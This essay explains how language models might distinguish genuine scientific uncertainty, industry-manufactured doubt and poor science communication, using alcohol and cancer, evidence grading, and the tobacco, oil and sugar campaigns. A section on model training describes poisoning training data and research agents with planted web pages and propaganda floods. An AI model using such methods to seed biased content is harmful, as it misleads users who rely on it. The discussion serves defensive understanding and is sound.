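# Teaching language models to tell genuine scientific uncertainty from manufactured doubt

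## Three sources of doubt about science

Chatbots run on language models, which are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and write replies to questions. People ask them whether a vaccine is safe or whether climate scientists really agree, and many of these questions express doubt. The doubt may be deserved, because researchers have not yet measured what is being asked about. A company or lobby group may have spread it on purpose. Or it may come from a badly worded headline. Developers who want a model to answer well have to teach it to tell these cases apart, which draws on epidemiology and the philosophy of science as much as on machine learning.

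Alcohol is a convenient example because all of these doubts surround one well-supported finding, that drinking causes cancer. In *Alcohol and Cancer Risk* (2025), the U.S. Surgeon General called the causal relationship "firmly established" and listed seven cancers that alcohol makes more likely: breast (in women), colorectal, oesophageal, liver, mouth, throat and voice box. The evidence comes from long-term studies of large numbers of people, experiments with rats and mice, and a known mechanism, in which the body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which damages DNA.

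Doubts about the link between alcohol and cancer can come from a researcher, a sponsor or a reader. The researcher's doubt appears in the same advisory, which asks for more research on how drinking patterns, such as bingeing, change the risk. For the sponsor's doubt, *News Media and the Influence of the Alcohol Industry* (Vallance, Vincent and colleagues, 2020), a study of press coverage, quotes the president of Beer Canada, a trade association, who told the *National Post* in January 2018 that "to claim that alcohol causes cancer, or can cause cancer, is not accurate". The reader's doubt is an invented but plausible example. In December 2024 the reader read in The Washington Times (2024) that a drink or two a day "could be just what the doctor ordered". In June 2026 the reader saw the headline of Nield's *One Drink of Alcohol a Day Raises Your Risk of 10 Cancers* (2026) and asked a chatbot,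 "Scientists keep changing their minds about alcohol, so does anyone really know?"

### What the terms mean

*Genuine uncertainty* is doubt that the available evidence warrants because it is thin, conflicting or imprecise. The researcher's doubt is of this kind, and research on moderate drinking offers many other examples. *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* (Lowry, 2024) summarises a review that the U.S. Congress requested from the National Academies. The review committee graded its certainty in each finding and gave none the top grade. It concluded with moderate certainty that women who drink moderately have a higher risk of breast cancer than women who never drink, but it could draw no conclusion about colorectal cancer when it compared moderate drinkers with lifelong abstainers. Ordinary research problems cause this uncertainty, because people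 under-report what they drink, studies define "moderate" differently, and many older studies grouped former drinkers with people who never drank.

None of this cast doubt on whether the link exists. The committee chose the cancers for its chapter on *Cancer* because earlier international reviews had already judged alcohol a cause of them. The open question was how much risk a small amount adds, and the disagreement runs in both directions. Researchers writing for the Institute of Alcohol Studies argue that the National Academies' review and two other influential reports underestimated alcohol's net harm.

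*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021), a comparison of five industries and organisations, including tobacco, coal and sugar, defines *manufactured doubt* as the "deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts and empirical evidence" in the service of some agenda, often a financial one. This excludes careless journalists, who don't mislead deliberately, and companies that defended a product before anyone could have discovered its harm. Evidence doesn't have to be altered to fit the definition, because Goldberg and Vandenberg also count cherry-picking, where a sponsor misleads by choosing which true results to show. A *doubt campaign* is manufactured doubt that is organised, with sponsors and a plan. The Beer Canada remark fits most of the definition, since the evidence was knowable in 2018 and brewers had sales to protect, but it is harder to establish whether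 the speaker knew the remark was wrong.

*Communication failure* covers doubt or false certainty that people create when they word, simplify or report findings badly, with no intent to mislead. The National Academies' committee found that moderate drinkers had lower death rates from all causes than people who never drank, and also more breast cancer. Both findings can be true, so the reader's two news stories contradict each other much less than they seem to. The phrase "Just what the doctor ordered" made a moderately certain association sound like a prescription.

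The 2026 headline has a different fault. IHME's *New global analysis confirms alcohol's complex relationship with health* (2026), the press release for the underlying review of 843 studies, links alcohol use to higher risk for all ten cancers examined, but lists only seven for people who have less than one drink a day. Nield gives the seven correctly further down. The Surgeon General also listed seven cancers, but not the same seven. IHME's list includes the pancreas and prostate, which the Surgeon General had listed as needing more research, and leaves out the mouth and voice box. A reader who compares the two lists could easily conclude that nobody knows anything, even though five cancers appear on both.

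*Dissent* is a broader word, and it leaves open whether the objector is right. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, use it for the act of objecting to a conclusion, especially a widely held one. They accept that dissent can benefit science but argue that some of it impedes science. *Consensus* is agreement, among those competent to judge, that the evidence supports a conclusion. The link between alcohol and cancer is an example. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts alcohol in its highest category, alongside tobacco and asbestos. The World Cancer Research Fund rates the evidence "convincing", its top grade, and the U.S. National Toxicology Program reached the same conclusion in 2000.

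Agreement of this sort is good evidence about the state of the research, but it can be manipulated. As de Melo-Martín (2023) points out in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, drug companies helped build a medical consensus that played down the risk of addiction to prescription opioids. In that case, a fair judge should have listened to the dissenters.

### Three questions about one doubt

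Arguments about a contested claim tend to mix up three questions: whether the claim is true, what the evidence now supports, and where the doubt came from. The truth of the claim does not depend on the date or on anyone's motives, but what the evidence supports changes as studies come in. Researchers first established the link between alcohol and cancer in the late 1980s, so an epidemiologist who doubted it in 1970 could have been reasonable but mistaken. Where the doubt came from is a historical question, and a person can answer it correctly while getting the other two wrong.

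A campaign can make use of a real gap in knowledge. In 2017 DrinkWise, an Australian organisation funded by the alcohol industry, drew criticism for posters with the words "It's not known if alcohol is safe to drink when you are pregnant". A cautious doctor might say something similar, meaning that nobody has found a safe amount, but people reading the poster could take it as reassurance. *Pregnancy, Fertility, Breastfeeding, and Alcohol Consumption*, a study of what industry-funded organisations tell the public, treats the poster as one instance of a possibly wider strategy of stressing uncertainties to draw attention away from known harms.

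A campaign can create doubt even when it uses only sound research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) shows how with a simulation in which scientists compare two actions. Action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε, but the scientists do not know whether B is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round they run *n* trials of whichever action they favour, share the results with their neighbours, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policy makers start out sceptical of B, run no trials, and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist reads every scientist's results and forwards to the policy makers only those that favour A.

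Such results exist because small studies are noisy. Suppose ε is 0.1 and each study has ten trials, both within the range the simulation covered. About one in six honest studies of B will then record four or fewer successes. If a policy maker starts out thinking B's success rate is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4, one study with exactly four successes should lower their confidence that the rate is 0.6 from 50% to about 31%. Three such studies, with no other evidence, should lower it to about 8%.

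Although the simulated policy makers also hear from scientists directly, under many settings they became nearly certain of the falsehood while the scientists reached the truth. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive. The scientists in the model are idealised, and policy makers can count the same study twice if it reaches them from both sides, so the result doesn't measure how much any actual campaign achieved. It does show that, in principle, selection alone can deceive, even if somebody who checked each forwarded study would find nothing wrong with it. Weatherall and colleagues also found that journalists who try to be fair to both sides can produce the same effect without meaning to deceive anyone.

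### Who makes a doubt and who passes it on

Goldberg and Vandenberg distinguish between manufacturers of doubt and "perpetuators", a group that would include the journalists in that model. Manufacturers manipulate information, and perpetuators, who may be reporters, bloggers, officials or members of the public, then spread it, knowingly or unknowingly. In one of their cases, the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, gave the U.S. government a report that blamed the sun for rising temperatures and included only the graphs that supported this view. Cabinet members praised the report. On Goldberg and Vandenberg's account, the officials who took up such material were spreading doubt that others had manufactured and that they themselves could not see through.

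The press does the same on a larger scale. Vallance and colleagues examined 75 articles about plans to put cancer warnings on alcohol in Canada and Ireland, and 57 of them included the industry's point of view. A reporter who quotes Beer Canada for balance may be sincere, and so may a reader who believes the quotation and repeats it to a chatbot. If the chatbot replies that this is manufactured doubt, it may be right about where the claim came from, but the reader will hear a false accusation of dishonesty.

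### How a language model acquires its view

A language model runs no experiments, so its output about alcohol and cancer comes from text and from people's judgements of text. A campaign to manufacture doubt can influence both.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The model becomes more likely to repeat claims that appear often in that text, and unless developers filter or weight the material, a lobby group's press release can count for as much as a cancer agency's review. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes how people can induce biases or errors in a model by publishing web pages that its developers train on, and can use other language models to write such pages in bulk. Some publishers seem to be trying this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that the TildeOpen model's developers filter Russian-language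 text partly because of the Pravda network, a propaganda operation that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone, apparently more to flood training data than to reach human readers.

That network focuses on politics, but a commercial sponsor could copy its method. Influence also doesn't always require that much content. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces how Wikipedia edits by a group of animal welfare advocates affected language models, using editing records the group shared with the researchers. The advocates worked openly and are not accused of deceit, but anyone could try to influence models the same way.

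After this first stage, developers train the model further on answers that people, or other models, have preferred. A campaign cannot directly influence this stage, but it may have shaped what the raters believe. The Surgeon General cites a 2019 survey in which only 45% of Americans recognised alcohol as a risk factor for cancer. Raters drawn from that public could well prefer an answer that gives "both sides" equal room over one that states the link flatly. Sponsor-written material could also mislead a rater who looks the question up.

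Finally, many systems search the web and read pages before they answer. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) is about the danger that pages where anyone can post will mislead systems that read many pages to compile a report. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) extends this concern to misleading science planted where AI systems will pick it up. Retrieved text is easier to trace than training text. A retrieved page has an address and often an author, so the system can look into who paid for it, but when a model repeats a sentence from its training, there is usually no sign of who wrote it.

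### Why the wording of a doubt is not enough

The National Academies stated that they could draw no conclusion about moderate drinking and colorectal cancer. That statement and the DrinkWise poster both report a lack of knowledge in calm, modest language, and the poster is, if anything, plainer. The differences lie outside the wording, in what the research showed at the time, what each author left out, and who stood to gain.

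Some of that evidence is hard to get. Goldberg and Vandenberg acknowledge that nobody can always determine the intent behind an organisation's actions, and that honest advocates also exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences. All five of their cases depended on internal company documents that came out in lawsuits. De Melo-Martín adds that people with bad motives hide them, that the many people behind a piece of research may have different motives, and that proof tends to surface years after the harm. A financial conflict of interest does not establish bad faith either, since plenty of scientists with industry money do sound work.

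The Beer Canada remark shows how much outside evidence can establish. Vallance and colleagues found 43 articles with direct statements from industry representatives; in 19 of them the statements distorted the evidence on cancer, and in 14 they denied it. They also report that the Canadian labelling experiment stopped after a month because of industry interference and resumed only without the cancer label. A pattern like this makes an honest mistake less likely. But the count only compares statements with the evidence, so we can't tell from it what any speaker believed. Vallance and colleagues also had a stake in the dispute, because they ran the experiment that the industry opposed.

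Even specialists who have all the relevant text can disagree about the label. One group of researchers studied 27 organisations with links to the alcohol industry, including Drinkaware, a British alcohol education charity, and concluded that they misled the public about cancer. In *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website*, Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018) objected that the analysis had ignored the wider content of the charity's site and the prominence it gave to the cancer risk. Larsen worked for Drinkaware. In *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari*, some of the original researchers stood by their findings and said they had already answered the criticism with further examples from Drinkaware. Both sides could read the whole website and knew who had paid for it, whereas a chatbot often has only a single sentence from someone it knows nothing about.

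## Finding out whether a question is open or was badly explained

A chatbot often can't tell who first spread a doubt, but it can usually find out what researchers know about the subject, so it makes sense to start there. If the evidence is thin or conflicting, the doubt is warranted no matter who spread it, and if a badly worded headline caused it, there may be no sponsor to look for.

### What exactly is in doubt

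Someone who says "the science isn't settled" may be questioning whether an effect exists, how large it is, how it works, or what to do about it. Research can answer one of these questions and leave the others open. With alcohol and cancer, the open question was the size of the risk at low doses. High-temperature superconductors carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory cannot explain. Laboratories have reproduced the effect since 1986, but physicists still argue about its cause.

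Whether an effect exists and how large it is are easy to confuse because researchers judge both from the same numbers. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia. Across the trials, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true figure plausibly lies) from 6 to 52. The whole range is above zero, so the estimate is precise enough to show that the drugs save some lives. But suppose patients would consider the treatment worthwhile only if it prevented at least 10 deaths per 1,000. The range includes benefits smaller than that, so reviewers should be less certain that the effect is important. If the threshold were 5 deaths, the whole range would be above it, and reviewers would not have this reason for doubt.

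Doubt about what to do depends on people's values as well as the facts. In a companion paper, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advise medical guideline panels to start from what patients value and to state those values openly. Two patients can agree on every number and still choose differently without either of them denying the science.

### Reading a systematic review

In a systematic review, researchers look for every study on a question, judge the quality of each and, where they can, combine the results. Medical reviewers often state their certainty with GRADE, a system that over 100 organisations have adopted, including the World Health Organization. They grade each outcome separately, using four levels of certainty. The meanings below follow *Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, and the wording follows Guyatt and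 colleagues.

| Grade | What reviewers believe about the true effect | How they would describe a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | It is close to the estimate | The treatment improves the outcome |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different | The treatment likely improves the outcome |
| Low | It may be substantially different | The treatment may improve the outcome |
| Very low | It is probably substantially different | We are very uncertain |

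Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain how to reach a grade in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international network of reviewers. Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies usually start at low, because people who choose a treatment may differ in other ways from people who don't. Reviewers lower the grade if the studies have design flaws, disagree for no known reason, address the question only indirectly or give imprecise answers, or if unpublished results are probably missing. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

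One of the chapter's sample tables covers probiotics for children who are taking antibiotics. Among children under five, diarrhoea fell from 22.3% to 8.9%, and the evidence was graded moderate because researchers lost track of many children during the trials. Among older children it fell from 11.2% to 9%, but the evidence was graded low because there were few cases and the interval ran from 5.9% to 13.6%. The answer to a parent who asks whether probiotics work should therefore depend on the child's age.

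A low grade doesn't always mean the question is open. Researchers can't randomly assign people to drink for thirty years, so the human evidence that alcohol causes cancer is largely observational and would normally start with a low grade. NHMRC acknowledges that randomised trials are not always the best design for public health decisions. The case against alcohol also includes animal experiments and a known mechanism, which a grade for the human studies alone may not reflect. A model therefore needs to know why a grade is low. If the reason is imprecision, the size of the effect is probably what remains open, but if the reason is study design, the model should look for other kinds of evidence.

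Models have not been good at making these judgements unaided. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about what those studies showed. The best model matched the reviewers 62% of the time. Models did worst where the reviewers had called an effect uncertain, often giving a definite answer instead. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the score is out of date, but this mistake is still worth testing for.

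Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked smaller, freely downloadable models to grade the evidence behind one-sentence medical claims. The typical model chose the right grade 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades. An expert who saw only the sentence would have struggled too, because about 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, which the study graded by ranking their automatically estimated risk of bias against that of other trials. A model should look up the review, because a claim's wording doesn't contain enough information to grade it.

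### When there is no recent review

If there is no review, a model can compare the estimates from individual studies. NHMRC advises checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, because studies whose intervals don't overlap are probably not measuring the same effect. The I² statistic estimates how much of the variation among studies is due to something other than chance. It is calculated from Q, a measure of that variation that would be about one less than the number of studies if chance alone were responsible. If five studies give a Q of 20, then I² = (20 − 4)/20 = 80%.

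Studies may disagree for a simple reason. If a drug works in severe cases but not in mild ones, their results will differ until somebody separates the two groups. Estimates also have to be independent to count separately, since ten papers about one set of patients amount to one estimate. Some results may also be missing. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) treats a body of small, industry-funded studies as a reason to suspect that unfavourable ones went unpublished.

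Surveys of experts measure agreement directly if the right experts answer. In *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked more than 3,000 Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Overall, 82% said yes, including 75 of the 77 climatologists who were actively publishing on climate but only 47% of the economic geologists. A reporter who interviewed only the economic geologists could have honestly described Earth scientists as split. Surveys also need a separate question for each kind of doubt, because experts who agree that people are warming the planet may still disagree about how fast.

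Another sign of an open question is that critics and defenders can each name a result that would count against their view. In the early 1990s, physicists who attributed superconductivity in copper oxides to magnetic fluctuations predicted that the paired electrons would have a symmetry called d-wave. The simplest theories based on vibrations of the crystal predicted a different symmetry. Experimenters built devices that could tell the two apart, and the results favoured d-wave. The results ruled out some theories but didn't settle the mechanism, because more elaborate vibration theories could also produce d-wave pairs. A critic who rejects every result and never says what evidence would be acceptable has a weaker case, although some dissenters were right long before anyone could run the decisive test.

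### Measuring opinion on superconductivity

In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to measure where physicists stand in this dispute. They began with 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 17,900. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive), guided by 25 examples that experts had prepared. Only 5,446 of these papers supported any mechanism.

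Magnetic fluctuations, crystal vibrations and strong interactions among electrons received the most support. Papers supported 1.79 mechanisms on average, which means many physicists favored more than one. Support also depended heavily on the material and shifted whenever someone discovered a new family of superconductors. "What causes high-temperature superconductivity?" may therefore be several questions, some more open than others.

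A plain count gives an obscure paper the same weight as a famous one, so Cheng and colleagues also tried multiplying each score by the paper's citations and by a factor that is higher for newer research techniques. The factor is e^(−0.05 × age), averaged over the techniques in the paper, where age is the number of years since the technique first appeared. It is about 0.37 for a 20-year-old technique and about 0.14 for a 40-year-old one.

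In copper oxides, weighting raised support for theories involving charge density waves, which are ripples in how electrons are distributed. In compounds known as heavy-fermion materials, it favoured a different kind of magnetic fluctuation. In pure elements, it shifted support away from crystal vibrations, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that reinterpretations are emerging. A controversy there would be surprising, because crystal vibrations are the textbook explanation for superconductivity in elements such as lead and mercury. Physicists may have stopped using new instruments to confirm what they already accept. If so, the weighting makes a settled question look more open than it is. The formula also gives a technique more weight for being new, whether or not it is good at distinguishing between theories.

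To check stability, the researchers rescored 50 randomly chosen papers with reworded instructions, reworded abstracts, different randomness settings and five different OpenAI models. The ranking of the mechanisms barely changed, and switching models made the most difference. These checks measure consistency, and five models from one company could all make the same mistake. The sample was also small, and if it resembled the whole collection, only about 15 of the 50 papers supported any mechanism.

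Cheng and colleagues warn that citations don't necessarily indicate truth, that their method can't distinguish citations that agree with a paper from those that object to it, and that it doesn't fully separate findings from authors' interpretations. They also found it hard to agree completely among themselves. The method seems useful for showing where specialists disagree. It would be riskier in a field with a doubt campaign, because it would count papers that a sponsor had paid for the same as any others.

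### How clear findings come to sound doubtful

Some doubts remain after all these checks only because somebody explained the evidence badly. The phrase "no evidence that" is a common cause. It can mean that nobody has looked, that the studies were too small to tell, or that good studies found little or no effect. Polzak and colleagues gave their models separate answers for these: "insufficient data", "uncertain effect" and "no difference". Only the last is a finding that the treatment makes no difference, and it requires strong evidence. For that finding, NHMRC requires a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any meaningful effect in either direction.

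Early pandemic advice on masks shows how much confusion the phrase "no evidence" can cause. In February 2020 Jerome Adams, then the U.S. Surgeon General, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" for the general public and health workers needed them. Many people noticed the tension between these reasons. On 3 April the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings, citing new studies showing that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Three days later, WHO still wrote in its guidance that there was "currently no evidence" that masks protected healthy people in the community. WHO was describing a lack of direct studies, but a reader could easily conclude that masks had been tested and found not to work.

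Scientists' knowledge about people without symptoms, the supply of masks, and the purpose of wearing one (to protect the wearer or everyone else) had all changed at once. People who heard only "don't wear a mask" and then "wear a mask" had good reason to feel misled. Some critics think officials did mislead them by playing down masks to protect the supply. Anthony Fauci, a leading government adviser, said in June 2020 that shortages had influenced the early advice. If any official knowingly understated the benefit, that was not a communication failure, so a model should explain what changed without vouching for everyone's motives.

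Reversing advice without explaining why can damage trust in unrelated advice. For *Adverse Outcomes Associated With Media Exposure to Contradictory Nutrition Messages* (2014), Rebecca Nagler surveyed Americans about news on foods such as wine, fish and coffee. Those who had seen more contradictory coverage were more confused about nutrition, and confused people were more inclined to distrust nutrition advice in general. Because this was a survey, the confusion may partly have other causes.

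Words for probability cause a less obvious problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90% and "likely" for at least 66%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how people in 24 countries interpret such statements. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so strong conclusions sounded weaker than they were. When the researchers printed the numbers beside the words, readers came closer to the intended meaning.

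Communicators sometimes leave uncertainty out because they fear that people will trust them less if they admit it. *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested whether this happens with 2,247 Americans. Each person read one invented news article about harm to farm workers from climate change, from laws on labelling genetically modified food, or from vibrating machinery. One version expressed no uncertainty. Each of the others added either that much was still unknown, that the effect lay between 5% and 22%, that future research might change the findings, or that some experts disagreed.

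Readers noticed the differences, but the first three kinds of uncertainty had no consistent effect on whether they believed the claim, trusted the source or intended to act. Expert disagreement lowered belief and trust among readers of the climate article, but the effect was small, roughly a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. Its effects were weaker and less consistent for the machinery article and not significant for the food article. Each person read a single article once, so the experiment can't show the effect of hearing for years that experts disagree. Gustafson and Rice also suggest, but didn't test, that doubt may spread from one question to another, so that readers who hear experts disagree about the effects of climate change start to doubt that it exists. If so, a model that mentions a disagreement should also say what the experts agree on.

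Cautiously worded findings may also reach fewer people. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, analysed over two million Twitter posts about research and found that users shared the more uncertain ones less. An experiment with posts written by a language model gave the same result. The bold version of a finding therefore tends to spread more widely, and the next bold finding may contradict it. Language models can add to the problem by summarising studies in stronger terms than the researchers used.

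### A procedure, with an example

A model, or a person, could work through a doubt in this order:

1. Restate the doubt as a specific claim, and decide whether it concerns existence, size, mechanism or action.
2. Find the latest systematic review of that claim, and read the grade, the reason for it and the confidence interval.
3. If there is no good review, compare independent estimates, look for surveys of the relevant experts, and see whether the two sides propose tests.
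4. Trace the wording that prompted the doubt, and check what the researchers meant by it.
5. Call the doubt genuine uncertainty if the evidence leaves the claim open, and a communication failure if the evidence is clear and bad wording explains the doubt. If neither fits, look into where the claim came from.

Suppose a passenger writes, "I read there's no evidence that compression stockings save lives on long flights. Are they a con?" The message contains two claims, that no evidence shows the stockings save lives and, by implication, that they do nothing. Schünemann and colleagues reproduce the results of a Cochrane review of nine trials. Among low-risk passengers, stockings cut the rate of symptomless blood clots from about 10 per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000, and the evidence for this is graded high. The reviewers could not estimate the effect on deaths, because none of the 2,821 participants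 died.

"No evidence" here means there were no deaths to compare. Even if 1 passenger in 940 died, a group of 2,821 would still have about a 5% chance of recording no deaths, so trials of this size could never detect a small change in a much rarer outcome. Whether stockings save lives is genuinely uncertain, although any benefit must be small because deaths are so rare. Concluding from this that stockings are "a con" reflects a communication failure, since they clearly do prevent clots. A good answer would include both points and leave the decision to the passenger, who may reasonably feel that avoiding a small risk of a clot without symptoms isn't worth ten hours in tight socks.

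## How past doubt campaigns worked and how they were proved

If the evidence is clear and bad wording doesn't explain a doubt, the next step is to find out who produced the doubt and whether they knew it was unfounded. Historians and courts have done this for a handful of industries, usually with records that the companies never meant to publish. These cases are among the best examples for developers who want to show a model what a doubt campaign looks like, although much more has been proved in some cases than in others.

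### Tobacco

Researchers suspected that smoking caused lung cancer before they had a strong case. In 1947 Ernest Kennaway, a British cancer researcher, published work that pointed to this conclusion, but as *Medicine and the Public* explains, statistical correlations carried little weight at the time. Doubt was still reasonable then, but it became much harder to defend in 1950, when large American and British studies found more heavy smokers among lung cancer patients than among other patients. In late 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues added experimental evidence that mice developed tumours after having cigarette tar painted on their skin.

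People inside the industry were reaching the same view. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research for the company and wrote that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and met researchers who worked for or with the cigarette companies. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

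The companies said something different in public. Their chief executives met in New York in December 1953 and asked John W. Hill, the head of a large public relations firm, for help. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that they would do better to support science than to shun it, and that they could use it to sow doubt. On 4 January 1954 they published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to investigate.

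The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, gave grants to respected scientists, and much of their work was sound. But a large share of it was on heredity or the basic biology of cancer, and was unlikely to show that cigarettes were harmful. As long as the research continued, the companies could answer each new finding by calling for more. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* recounts that in 1957 U.S. Surgeon General Leroy Burney called excessive smoking "one of the causative factors of lung cancer". Four years later the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, told newspapers that recent findings tended to "weaken rather than support" the case against smoking.

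In the most famous document, a marketing proposal from 1969, someone at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, wrote that "doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The memo establishes a strategy, but it doesn't prove bad faith on its own, since an executive who sincerely thought the evidence weak might also have wanted the public to doubt it. The reports from 1953 and 1958 provide that evidence by showing what scientists in the industry believed while the companies were denying it.

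The tobacco industry changed its tactics as the science advanced. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (De Camargo, 2026) describes how the industry moved in the late 1970s from disputing the findings to defending smokers' freedom, often through spokespeople who appeared to be independent. When evidence accumulated that smoke also harms bystanders, the companies went back to attacking research and researchers.

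Until the 1990s, outsiders could only guess about most of this. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) describes how somebody leaked a few thousand secret documents to a tobacco control researcher in 1994. Millions more followed in 1998 under a settlement between the tobacco companies and the attorneys general of 46 states.

The U.S. government used these records in a civil racketeering case against the companies. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in a 1,682-page opinion. She found that they had covered up the risks of smoking for decades, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Philip Morris and its parent company said the law and the trial evidence didn't support the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court upheld the relevant parts in 2009,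 according to later cases on vLex, a legal database. A civil case needs less proof than a criminal one, but few historical claims about anyone's intentions have been upheld after this much cross-examination.

Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections and to keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years, as Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* notes. After years of appeals, the corrections ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018. A further order, which the Justice Department's *Court issues order requiring cigarette companies post corrective statements* describes, brought them to shop displays from July 2023, 69 years after the "Frank Statement."

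Nobody can say how many years of smoking the campaign added, because addiction, advertising and habit also kept people smoking. But researchers can measure narrower delays. Landman and Glantz (2009) found that Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" strategy delayed a government assessment of secondhand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. The industry had tried to discredit Glantz's research on secondhand smoke, so he was not a neutral observer, but anyone can now check the documents behind the claim.

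### Oil companies and the climate

Oil companies had done some of the research that they later cast doubt on. In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's managers that scientists generally agreed that the most likely way people were influencing the climate was by burning fossil fuels. Exxon then began its own measurements and modelling. In 1979 a panel of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. That range was wide, and some of the uncertainty about the size of the effect was genuine.

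In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. On average, the scientists had projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and 0% for one that does no better than assuming no change. For example, if the world warms by 0.20 °C per decade, a forecast of 0.15 °C scores 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75%. The company's projections averaged 72%, at least as good as those of independent scientists.

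Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing in October 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. In 2000, after Exxon's merger with Mobil, the new company ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science". *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared such advertisements with the companies' scientific papers and internal documents. Of those that took a position, 83% of the papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12% of the advertisements did, while 81% expressed doubt.

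In April 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, also drafted a communications strategy with people from Exxon, Chevron and several think tanks, including the Marshall Institute. The drafters wrote that they would achieve victory when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". They proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate and put them in touch with journalists. Someone leaked the draft to *The New York Times* within weeks, and industry officials replied that it was only a proposal. The draft therefore proves what the drafters wanted, but not that anyone carried out every part of the plan.

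ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. It accuses its critics of quoting selectively and points out that its scientists published their work openly. Critics of the 2017 study add that, before the merger, most of the papers came from Exxon and most of the advertisements from Mobil. In 2019 a New York judge cleared the company of misleading investors about the costs of climate regulation, a narrower question than whether it had misled the public about science.

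The company's scientists did publish openly, which makes this case unusual. Journalists who found the internal documents in 2015 showed what managers had been told, but anyone could already have compared the scientists' papers with the advertisements. A model could make the same comparison today for other companies that publish research.

The effect of these campaigns on policy is harder to establish. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in 2001. In notes prepared for a meeting with an industry coalition, State Department officials credited the coalition's input as part of the reason. But in 1997 the U.S. Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and a senator could oppose such a treaty without doubting the science.

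### Sugar

The sugar industry couldn't plausibly deny that sugar damages teeth. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) quotes the 1950 annual report of the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body. In that report, the foundation accepted that there was evidence against sugar and that most dentists had wanted people to eat less of it. It gave its aim as controlling tooth decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake".

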